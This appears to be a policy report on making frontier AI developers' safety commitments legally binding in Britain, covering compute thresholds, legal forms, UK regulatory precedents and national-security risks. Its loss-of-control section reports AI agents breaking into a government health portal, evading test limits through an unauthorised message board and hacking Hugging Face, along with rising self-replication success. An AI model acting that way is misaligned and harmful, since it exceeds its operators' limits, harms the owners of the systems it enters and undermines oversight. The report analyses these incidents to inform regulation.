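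Making companies follow their own frameworks, as California largely does, gives them a reason to promise less. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, argues that competition already weakens voluntary promises, because safety costs money and each company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to do the same. Legal liability would add to that pressure, but it would also stop companies from gaining an advantage by quietly ignoring what they had promised.

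The usual remedy is to set minimum contents for every framework, which developers could exceed. In the pathogen example, regulations might require each developer to have a threshold for biological weapons, to measure it against what novices can do without the model, and to let outsiders attack the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the EU's code already works somewhat like this, since signatories' frameworks must meet set criteria for managing risk. The same paper suggests basing the minimum on existing practice. If some companies already publish detailed thresholds or hire outside auditors, others cannot easily claim that doing so is impractical.

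Companies may treat a minimum as all they need to do, and it will be low if officials copy whatever most of the industry finds comfortable. Parliament would also have to decide how firmly to enforce promises above the minimum, because companies will stop making them if they bind as firmly as the rest, and the public cannot rely on them if they do not bind at all. As a compromise, it could enforce each extra promise but let a company withdraw it for future models after giving public notice. The draft clause would allow this, because it fixes the framework separately for each model.

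### Who would have to comply

A law on frontier developers has to define them. The Seoul definition of frontier models, those that match or exceed the most advanced, covers the right developers but leaves a company unsure whether it is one of them. OpenAI, for example, could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Lawmakers have therefore looked for a measurable criterion, and most have chosen the computing power used in training.

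Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate it. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. So:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in California and New York. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold but under the American ones. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion, training it on 50 trillion tokens would take only 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

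A company can make this simple estimate before training starts, so it can know in advance whether the law will apply. But any fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could match the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two. The new model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶.

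Improvements made after pretraining, the initial stage of training, cause a different problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most frontier laws assume that models become more capable through bigger pretraining runs. Developers also improve models by rewarding correct answers in later training and by letting models reason for longer before answering. California's SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold. The EU counts "cumulative" training compute, a phrase that Caputo thinks would have to be read quite broadly to cover the gains from reasoning. Neither counts the computing that a model uses while answering. Caputo also reported signs that pretraining was running short of good data. Models have improved enormously since then, but the legal problem exists whether or not pretraining was running short.

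Ritchie and colleagues suggest a moving threshold, which could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run so far. The 1.2 × 10²⁶ model would stay covered until someone used more than 1.2 × 10²⁷. This threshold would keep up with growth in the largest training runs, but it would rise while the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, so dangerous models would be more likely to fall below it than below a fixed threshold.

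A revenue test exempts small firms and is easy to check, but it misses a well-funded start-up that has trained a frontier model and not yet sold anything, and it could miss a company that gives its models away. California's failed SB 1047 used a training-cost threshold of $100 million. The Tony Blair Institute objected that costs may fall and that someone could build a small model specifically to do harm.

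Capability tests come closest to measuring the risks the law is meant to address. They are circular if used alone, though, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires its developer to test it. Ministerial designation can cover cases that a formula would miss. But it gives companies less certainty and invites lobbying, and a minister might hesitate to name an American company during trade talks.

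The best option is to combine several ways of deciding which developers are covered. The Act could define frontier models by their capabilities, as the Seoul commitments do. Regulations could set a computing threshold above which the law presumes that a model qualifies, and exempt firms below a certain revenue unless their model does unusually well on dangerous tasks. A minister could add or remove a company and publish the reasons. The EU's system already has the capability definition, the presumption and the designation. Caputo expects the computing threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, since it is the only clear line, which is a good reason to review it every year. The Tony Blair Institute also prefers a mixture of measures, and would keep the numbers out of the Act so that officials can update them.

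Keeping the group of developers small affects how the duties should work. Schuett and colleagues favour principles partly because a handful of very rich companies can cope with some legal uncertainty. A university laboratory or a start-up with thirty staff could not, and would need clearer rules or an exemption.

The definition would also have to deal with companies that modify someone else's model. A firm could download an open-weight frontier model, remove its safeguards and publish the result, using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train the original. The firm would not have trained a frontier model in any ordinary sense, and it would have no duties if the law counted only the computing power it had used itself.

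## What legal form could the duties take?

Parliament could turn the developers' promises into law in at least five ways. The most suitable is probably the combination Britain already uses for telecoms security: an Act containing the main duties, regulations for details that will change, and a statutory code of practice on methods. A licence would be stricter and a contract quicker, but each has a serious weakness.

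### Five forms compared

| Form | Who writes it | How fast it can change | How Parliament checks it | What proves a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in an Act | Parliament, usually from a minister's draft | Often a year or more, because it takes another Act | Both Houses can amend every line | The developer did not do what the Act requires |
| Short Act plus regulations | A minister, using powers in the Act | Usually months | A vote on the whole text, or a chance to object to it | The developer did not do what the regulations require |
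| Duty plus statutory code | A minister or regulator | Usually months | Often 40 days in which either House can reject it | The developer broke the duty; ignoring the code is evidence of this |
| Licence | A regulator, which sets conditions for each company | Weeks or months | Only through the Act that created the licence | The developer had no licence, or broke a condition |
| Undertaking or contract | The government and the company together | As soon as both agree | Usually not at all | The developer broke the agreed wording |

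Regulations go through Parliament in one of two main ways. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must vote to approve them. Under the negative procedure, they take effect unless either House objects.

The legal form affects how hard a breach is to prove. In the earlier pathogen example, an outside team got past a developer's filters in four days, and the developer released the model anyway. If an Act required "reasonable grounds" for the release, lawyers and experts would argue in court about whether four days was long enough. If regulations required filters to withstand ten days of attack, the breach would be obvious, but ten days might be the wrong number a year later. If a statutory code set the ten-day standard instead, the developer could argue that it had protected the public just as well in another way, for example by checking who its users were.

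Under a licensing system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, and releasing it without permission would itself be a breach. Britain licenses nuclear sites this way. Licensing each company would be fairly simple, but approving each model would require officials who could judge a safety case within weeks. If there were too few of them, they would either delay releases or approve them without proper scrutiny.

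An undertaking is a promise to a public authority that a court can enforce. Companies usually give one in return for something. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer ARM in 2016, it gave binding undertakings under the takeover rules to keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British staff within five years. The Tony Blair Institute's list of possible penalties for AI developers includes denying them government contracts or access to resources such as the health database UK Biobank. The government could also offer these contracts and access in exchange for safety undertakings.

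The government could put the commitments into contracts with developers without a new Act, which makes contracts the fastest option. But a developer that refused to sign would not be bound. Only the government could normally sue for a breach, and a court would usually award compensation for the government's own losses, which have little to do with the danger to the public.

### Three British precedents

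Britain has recently made three technology security laws that replaced voluntary codes, official advice or loosely worded duties.

| | Connected devices | Telecoms security | Online safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Voluntary code, October 2018 | Government review, July 2019 | Voluntary interim codes, December 2020 |
| Act passed | December 2022 | November 2021 | October 2023 |
| First main duties applied | April 2024 | October 2022 | March 2025 |
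| Form | Act and regulations | Act, regulations, code and ministerial directions | Act and codes |
| Highest fine | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 10% of turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Each of the three took at least three years from start to finish. After Parliament passed each Act, companies had between ten and seventeen months before the main duties applied, partly because someone still had to write the regulations or codes. A short Act on frontier AI could pass quickly, but its main duties might still not apply for a year or more.

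### Connected devices

The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) had thirteen guidelines for makers of internet-connected products such as baby monitors, door locks and televisions. Officials put three of them first, on default passwords, reports of security flaws, and software updates, because they expected these to bring the largest benefits soonest. The new regime set compulsory security requirements on only these three subjects, leaving out the other ten guidelines, which dealt with matters such as encryption and the safe storage of passwords.

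Two of the three also lost most of their substance. The 2018 code said companies should act on reported flaws "in a timely manner". The UK government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) only require a company to publish a contact point and say when people who report a flaw will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates. A manufacturer that acknowledged every report and provided progress updates but fixed nothing would probably comply. The code also called for timely software updates, but the Regulations only require manufacturers to publish how long they will provide updates, and set no minimum period.

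The password rule remained and became more exact. For instance, manufacturers may not use a series of passwords such as "password1" and "password2", or base a password on public information.

The Regulations also contain a rule that would suit frontier AI. A manufacturer can choose any update period but cannot shorten it after publishing it. The draft clause on stopping would limit changes to safety frameworks in a similar way.

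Other parts of the regime had no equivalent in the code. According to the UK government's *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Product Security) regime*, importers and distributors have duties too, and no one may supply a product without a statement of compliance. Under the UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2022), a minister can fine a company that more likely than not broke a duty, and can add up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues. The company can appeal to a tribunal and need not pay until the tribunal decides.

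The law seems to have had some effect. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, checked whether 491 manufacturers of popular devices around the world had a public way to report flaws. The share that had one rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 40.5% in 2025. The largest yearly rise, from 24% to 35.6%, came in 2024, when the British duties took effect. At three British retailers, every popular manufacturer in the sample had a reporting policy.

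That is encouraging, but some of the rise after 2022 would probably have happened anyway. The share had already reached 27% that year, before any British duty applied, and other countries were also preparing rules. Only 27.7% of manufacturers had both a policy and a published timetable for responding, as British law requires, although some companies in this global sample may not sell in Britain. The figures also do not show whether companies fix the flaws that people report.

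Enforcement has been light. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the regime, assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 reporting policies in 2025/26. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes this work as "building evidence for future enforcement". The report mentions advice and corrective action in these cases, but no fines.

The regime also suggests how fast regulations can change in practice. Ministers had decided to exempt cars by the time the duties took effect in April 2024, but they needed new regulations to do it, and OPSS's *Regulations* shows that these were made in 2025. Although the change was uncontroversial, carmakers spent months under rules that the government did not think should apply to them.

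Ministers have since made regulations under which a device with a valid Japanese or Singaporean security label counts as meeting the British requirements. This is a precedent for accepting safety documents that AI developers have written for California or the EU.

### Telecoms networks

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 is a closer model for frontier AI, because it concerns national security and a small number of large companies. Before the Act, telecoms providers had a general legal duty to manage security risks, but largely decided for themselves what that involved. The Act requires them to take appropriate and proportionate measures against security breaches. Regulations set out what these measures must include, such as controlling who can get into sensitive systems. A code of practice then lists 258 technical measures, which the larger providers should have in place by a series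 of dates ending on 31 March 2028.

Departing from the code does not by itself break the law, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a provider to explain why it has done so and must take the code into account when deciding whether the provider has broken its duties. Companies with a relevant turnover below £50 million must obey the Act but need not follow the code.

The Act also allows ministers to intervene over high-risk suppliers, as LexisNexis' *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 (2021 c 31)* notes. In October 2022 they used this power to order 35 companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The companies had until then been working from voluntary government guidance. The orders made that guidance binding on named companies, although ministers first gave the operators eleven more months to meet one interim deadline.

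So far, evidence of the Act's effect comes mainly from the regulator. Ofcom (2026) reported on 38 large and medium providers for the year to September 2025. They had improved at tracking old equipment and handling incidents, and Ofcom thought the Act had often made them manage old equipment more effectively than they otherwise would have. But about half of the seven largest providers were likely to miss the code's dates for controlling access to their systems, and more than half found it impractical or uneconomic to test new equipment properly before signing a contract.

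Ofcom did not use its enforcement powers under the Act that year. It received only nine reports of cyber incidents and was investigating whether that figure was realistic. The law has changed what companies do, but nobody has yet shown that it has reduced successful attacks.

The Act puts duties on telecoms providers but not on their suppliers, so each provider has to control its suppliers by contract. Ofcom found that some suppliers would not agree to the necessary oversight, even when they were regulated telecoms companies themselves. A British bank or power company would probably find it even harder to make OpenAI or Google accept its inspections, so a frontier AI law should put duties directly on the developer.

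Changing the code is quicker than passing an Act, but it isn't fast. DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026) says officials consulted on the first revision from August to October 2025, then surveyed companies about costs until late January. They published the new text on 3 June 2026. In *Telecoms* (2026), Osborne Clarke expected it to take effect around mid-July, nearly eleven months after the consultation began, unless either House of Parliament objected. DSIT estimated that the changes could cost each provider £1.9 million to £3.2 million initially and up to £445,000 a year afterwards.

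Companies can also come to treat a detailed code as a checklist. ISPreview, a telecoms news site, complains that Ofcom's way of monitoring compliance pushes some telecoms providers to do this, although the government wants them to consider their security as a whole.

### Terrorist and child abuse content

The Online Safety Act's duties also took years to come into force. Ministers proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In December 2020, while preparing the law, they published voluntary interim codes on terrorist content and on the sexual abuse of children. Companies could follow these immediately, so the government had measures to point to before the statutory duties applied. Ofcom's first statutory codes took effect more than four years after the interim codes were published.

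Under these codes, unlike the telecoms one, a company that follows all the measures recommended for its service counts as having met the duties they cover. A company can use other methods, but must then keep a record of them and may have to prove that they work. This "safe harbour" gives companies certainty and a strong reason to follow the code. It would be risky for frontier AI, because a developer could follow an outdated code, release a dangerous model, and still comply with the law. The telecoms version, where the code is only evidence, is safer while testing methods are changing quickly.

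As with devices, the law was much broader than the voluntary codes in some respects and narrower in others. It applies to many more kinds of illegal content, and companies can no longer opt out. But the interim code on child abuse also expected companies to look for new abuse images, while Ofcom's first statutory codes concentrated on images the authorities had already identified. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed adding measures on new images.

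Some evidence suggests that compulsion worked where voluntary codes had not. By October 2025, two file-sharing services had started checking uploads against databases of known abuse images after Ofcom investigated them. The same month, Ofcom issued its first fine under the Online Safety Act, charging the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. It is much harder to tell whether there is less abuse material online as a result.

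### How frontier AI differs

A frontier law would cover far fewer companies than the device or online safety regimes, and probably fewer than the 38 telecoms providers that Ofcom supervises closely. This makes licences and individual undertakings more practical than they would be for thousands of manufacturers. It also means the companies would dominate any consultation on detailed rules, since few outsiders know as much about their models. The consultation on the telecoms code received just 30 responses.

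Most of these companies are also foreign. A telecoms provider has masts and cables in Britain and cannot easily leave, and a device usually has an importer or a shop that inspectors can visit. An AI developer can sell access to a model over the internet without having infrastructure, an importer or a shop in Britain. If a regulator refused such a company a licence, British customers would lose the model while customers elsewhere kept using it, so ministers would be under pressure to give in.

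Frontier AI differs from telecoms most in how fast it changes. Anthropic brought at least five versions of its safety framework into force in the eleven months Britain took to revise one telecoms code. A code for frontier AI that listed hundreds of technical measures, with deadlines up to six years away, would be out of date before most of them applied. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better placed to judge a company's safety practices than to write detailed rules for them. If that is right, a code should explain what makes a test or safety case convincing.

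The Tony Blair Institute goes further and advises the government not to write existing voluntary commitments into an Act at all, since this might limit its options later. This advice makes sense for technical details, but less for the simplest duties. A requirement to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents is unlikely to go out of date. Parliament could write it into the Act and bring it into force within a few months. Regulations could come next, followed by the code.

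### How much power should ministers have?

The more an Act leaves to regulations, the less Parliament decides. For example, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act, which covers internet-connected devices, left much of the detail of manufacturers' duties to regulations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Draft security requirements for IoT products covered by PSTI Act published* (2023). MPs and peers passed the Act in December 2022 but did not vote on the three requirements until the following year.

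In November 2021 two House of Lords committees complained that governments were increasingly using "skeleton" bills, which mostly give ministers powers to decide the policy later. The AI agent clause also leaves the policy for ministers to decide. Parliament's later vote on the regulations is a weak check, since the House of Commons has not rejected any regulations since 1979.

People who worry about burdens on business are usually the ones who object to letting ministers change the rules by regulation, but people who want strict AI laws have as much reason to object. A minister who can tighten the rules by regulation can generally loosen them the same way. During trade talks with the US, for example, a government could raise a computing threshold until the rules covered almost no developers, and Parliament would probably let it.

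The government defends its powers in the cyber security bill by saying it needs to update the rules quickly. The UK government's *Futureproofing* (2025) says that since Britain left the EU, ministers have had no suitable power to update the NIS regime without a new Act, and that the rules have fallen behind as a result. As introduced, the bill gave ministers eleven powers to make regulations. Before bringing a new kind of service into the regime, they must consult, win a vote in both Houses, and show that the service is essential to the economy or daily life. They cannot use the powers to create criminal offences or to regulate anything unconnected with networks and information systems.

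These safeguards are worth having, though some do more than others. Consultation can change what the rules require. The trade body Comms Council UK's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) reports that, after consulting, the government dropped its proposal that telecoms companies restart network equipment at least once a month. Requiring an affirmative vote makes a minister explain the regulations in public, but such votes rarely block them.

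Compulsory reviews are easy to leave until the last minute. The UK Parliament's *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* (2021) required ministers to publish a report within five years, by mid-November 2026, on how well the law was working. The UK government's *Call for evidence on the impact and effectiveness* (2026) came out on 17 August and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government inquiry into Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 sections 1-13* (2026), closed on 12 October. That left officials about five weeks to consider the evidence and write the report. Five years is also far too long to wait to review a law on frontier AI.

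Expiry clauses are more effective because a minister cannot ignore them. In July 2014 Parliament passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act in four days. It let ministers require phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. Because the Act was due to expire at the end of 2016, the government had to introduce a fuller bill, which Parliament examined for nine months. But an expiry date on a whole frontier law would be dangerous, because developers could delay and hope that it lapsed.

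A better arrangement would keep the main duties permanent and let only the regulations expire, perhaps after three years, unless both Houses renewed them. Parliament could also demand to see important regulations in draft. For some other kinds of order, ministers must already give Parliament 60 days to comment on a draft, and must consider its committees' recommendations before asking for a final vote. The same procedure would let MPs and peers suggest changes, which an ordinary vote on regulations does not.

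The Act can also limit what ministers do. The Tony Blair Institute recommends the approach Parliament took to self-driving cars, which combines a clear aim with flexible detail. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers write the safety principles, but they must aim for cars that drive at least as safely as careful and competent humans. A frontier law could likewise name the risks it covers, set the maximum fine, and bar ministers from using regulations to weaken the main duties. Ministers could then update the technical details quickly, but a government that wanted to abandon the law would need Parliament to repeal it.

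## Which AI risks would count as national security risks?

A narrow frontier law would have to cover help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI systems, theft of model weights by hostile states, and harm to critical infrastructure. All five would count as national security risks on almost any reading of British law. Many other risks might count too, because Parliament has never defined national security in general terms and judges mostly leave the question to ministers. An Act that names the risks it covers would be safer than one that relies on the phrase "national security" alone.

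The public evidence on the five risks is uneven. It is strongest on cyber attack and weakest on stolen model weights.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country on 13 October 2026. His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists could develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said this had not happened yet. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he also worried about "comparatively low sophistication actors" becoming more capable if governments failed to put guardrails around the technology.

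AISI's tests give him some support. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. But EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* notes that the models AISI tested had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

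Someone with a good plan is also still far from being able to make a weapon. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, so the models made no measurable difference to the main result. But today's models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so the trial now offers little reassurance.

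Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, thinks well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports her view that AI adds to the expertise people already have, while materials, equipment, know-how and delivery are still obstacles for everyone else. If she is right, a threshold based only on how much a model helps novices would miss the people most likely to succeed. A law should also require developers to test how much their models help trained scientists.

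There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons. Terrorists have used them without AI, as when the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, so even modest technical help could matter.

### Cyber attack

AISI measures cyber ability partly by setting models tasks of known difficulty. By late 2025, models completed about half of the tasks suited to an apprentice, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then tracks the longest tasks that models can complete. In December 2025 it said the length of these tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that by May 2026 AISI had found the length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above even that trend.

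Suppose a model can reliably complete a task that takes an expert one hour. A year later, models would manage tasks that take an expert nearly three hours at the eight-month rate, or more than five hours at the five-month rate.

Attackers are already using these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, though he did not say whether it had helped them.

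It is harder to show how much damage AI has added. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, but did not say how many involved AI. Defenders also benefit from AI's skills. According to Narayan, the government's pilot programmes used AI to find vulnerabilities across 548 collections of code. An attacker with the same models could have searched for many of the same vulnerabilities.

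### Loss of control

McCallum first raised this risk in a speech in October 2025, when he described "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that might evade human control. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. The House of Lords Library wrote in a briefing for a debate in January 2026 that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control.

The same briefing describes two ways people could lose control of AI systems. They can lose it passively, by trusting a system too much or letting it act too fast for anyone to follow. A system can also actively undermine their control, either because someone designed it to or because it pursues aims its developer did not intend. AISI found that some of the abilities a model would need to undermine control were improving. In its tests of the skills a model needs to copy itself to other computers, success rates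 rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and accessed files that were not public (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that the delay lasted months.

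In July several OpenAI agents under test got round their limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, gave this account in a letter asking Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

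That summer, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models. Even the government's specialists at AISI reported an incident in which an agent did something they did not intend. On the day of McCallum's 2026 speech, OpenAI told MPs that more cases might come to light.

These incidents show that agents will go well beyond their instructions, and that developers can be slow to notice or to tell anyone. The incidents are weaker evidence that people could not have stopped the agents. Narayan describes operators setting a task and leaving the agent to work on it for hours or days. The agents were still pursuing those tasks, and in most cases someone watching could presumably have switched them off.

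The incidents still belong in a national security law. If a foreign spy had entered a government's health portal and read private files, nobody would have doubted that it was a security matter, and the files were just as exposed when an AI agent did it. A definition limited to agents that nobody could stop would have excluded nearly everything that happened in 2026, so the law should also cover agents that break into other people's systems against their operators' instructions. It should apply to anyone testing a frontier model, including AISI.

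McCallum's tone had changed by October 2026. He said that humans had no experience of facing an actor "smarter than we are".

### Theft of model weights

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The case for covering theft therefore depends on who would want the weights and what they could do with them. A thief could remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer knowing, which would make most of the other duties in a frontier AI law ineffective.

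Britain faces capable spies. MI5's caseload of threats from states has quadrupled in a decade, and it now spends more on countering them than it did during the Cold War. According to CNN, Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, pointed to a recent MI5 alert to universities about Chinese espionage and to the first convictions for national security offences linked to Beijing. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, warned of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead of Russia and China (Fortune (2026)). This evidence is not specific to AI developers, and the agencies have an interest in describing the threat as serious, but hostile states are very likely to be interested in frontier models.

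A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, from bribing staff to attacking the hardware. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including MiniMax, which signed the Seoul commitments, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. A duty to protect weights would not cover this kind of copying, and it is debatable whether it should, since the copying is partly an ordinary commercial dispute.

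### Critical infrastructure

Harm to critical infrastructure overlaps with the other risks, because a cyber attack or an out-of-control AI agent would usually cause it, but it illustrates how large their effects could be. In the January 2026 debate, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords described a power cut in Berlin that hit 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes on a Saturday. Many had no power until the following Wednesday. The speaker acknowledged that the power cut had nothing to do with AI, but a successful AI-assisted attack on an electricity network might have similar effects.

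States are already attacking infrastructure. McCallum cited a Russian cyber attack on Polish energy systems. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, cites pro-Russian hackers who stole sensitive files about RAF and Royal Navy bases in October 2025. Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like Australia's (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The comparison is odd because the Australian agent read files on a statistics portal, which is far less serious than a power cut. There is no public evidence so far that AI has caused a major failure of an essential service in Britain.

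A law on developers would therefore work better if it treated damage to infrastructure as a test of a risk's severity rather than as a separate risk. A developer would assess, for instance, whether its model could help someone disrupt the electricity supply for days, without needing a separate programme of "infrastructure testing".

### What national security means in law

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind takeovers that threaten national security, including takeovers of AI companies. The Act does not define national security. Some MPs wanted it to list factors for ministers to consider, but the government refused, arguing that it needed to be able to respond to new threats.

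The courts have interpreted "national security" broadly. The leading case concerned Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani imam in Oldham, whom the Home Secretary wanted to deport for allegedly supporting militants abroad. His lawyers argued that he could threaten Britain's security only if his activities were aimed at Britain. In 2001 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected this argument and held that a real possibility of harm to Britain was enough, even if the harm was indirect.

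Lord Hoffmann said that national security plainly meant "the security of the United Kingdom and its people". He said it was for ministers, who had access to intelligence and answered to voters, to judge whether something threatened it. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which took place between the hearing and the judgment, strengthened his view.

Later judges have mostly agreed. In 2021 the Supreme Court criticised the Court of Appeal for making its own assessment of the risk from Shamima Begum, who had left London as a teenager to join Islamic State. In 2024 the High Court upheld an order under the 2021 Act requiring LetterOne, an investment company whose Russian founders were under sanctions, to sell a broadband firm in the east of England.

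Courts can still rule against ministers, though they are much more likely to question how a minister responded to a threat than whether the threat existed. In 2004 the House of Lords accepted the government's view that terrorism threatened the life of the nation, but held that locking up foreign suspects without trial was disproportionate and discriminatory.

### What the label changes

The words "national security" would matter legally if they formed part of the test for using a power, but would have little effect in the title of an Act. If a minister could stop a model's release "in the interests of national security", a court would largely accept the minister's view that those interests required it. If the test were instead whether the model gave substantial help in making a biological weapon, the court could ask for evidence of that help.

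National security is outside the powers of the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly, so Westminster could pass a frontier AI law limited to national security without seeking their consent. A law that also regulated AI in hospitals or schools would involve matters that these legislatures control.

Secrecy would affect the companies more directly. Suppose an informant tells MI5 that a hostile group can get round a model's safeguards, a minister orders the developer to withdraw the model from British customers, and the developer challenges the order in court. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the government can ask the judge to hear the intelligence in a closed session, without the developer or its lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, would argue on the company's behalf, but could not normally discuss the case with the company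 after seeing the secret evidence. This would be a poor way to settle a technical dispute, because the developer's engineers are the people most likely to know whether the safeguards work.

A minister might not have to consult the developer beforehand either. In 1984 the House of Lords held that Margaret Thatcher's government could ban trade unions at GCHQ without consulting them, because consultation might have provoked the disruption ministers feared. An Act could require consultation except in an emergency, and developers would have good reason to insist on it.

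The public would also learn less, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets officials withhold information to safeguard national security if secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. Officials can withhold anything that comes from or relates to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ without weighing the public interest.

That second exemption became more important in October 2026, when McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. The centre draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities". Constantin reports that McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth". The usual rules apply to requests for AISI's own documents, but officials could refuse to release an assessment that AISI had received from the centre, however strong the public interest in seeing it.

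The centre is still a sensible idea. MI5 knows things about terrorists and foreign states that AISI's researchers cannot discover by testing a model, and the researchers can tell MI5 which threats are technically plausible. But a single official view is risky because, if it is wrong, fewer people in government will be able to say so, as happened with intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

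### A closed list or an open definition

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among the ten gaps it identified in British law. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. A law that referred to national security without defining it would leave most of that decision to whichever minister was in office.

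Parliament has at least three models for setting which AI risks count as national security risks. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 leaves national security undefined. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5 the job of protecting national security, "in particular" against threats such as espionage, terrorism and sabotage, but does not limit the job to the threats it names. California's SB 53 uses a closed list of catastrophic risks.

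The threats Parliament named when it set out MI5's role in 1989 all come from people. An AI agent that breaks into a government portal on its own is not obviously a spy, a terrorist or a saboteur, but MI5 can still work on the problem because the list is not exhaustive. An open definition suits an intelligence service, which has to look for threats nobody has thought of, better than it suits a law on companies. A developer needs to know what to test for and could face a large fine if it guessed wrong.

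A closed list might read:

> (1) A "frontier security risk" is a real possibility that a frontier model will contribute substantially to large-scale death or injury, or to serious disruption of an essential service or of government, by:
>
> (a) helping anyone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
>
> (b) carrying out a cyber attack, or helping anyone to do so;
>
> (c) acting outside the limits its operator has set, or in a way its operator cannot stop; or
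>
> (d) being stolen.
>
> (2) A minister may add a risk to this list by regulations that both Houses have approved, but may not remove one.

The opening words set a high bar for harm so that the Act would not apply to every model that can write malicious code. Incident reporting would need a lower bar, because a regulator would want to hear about the Hugging Face hack even though it did not cause large-scale injury or disrupt an essential service.

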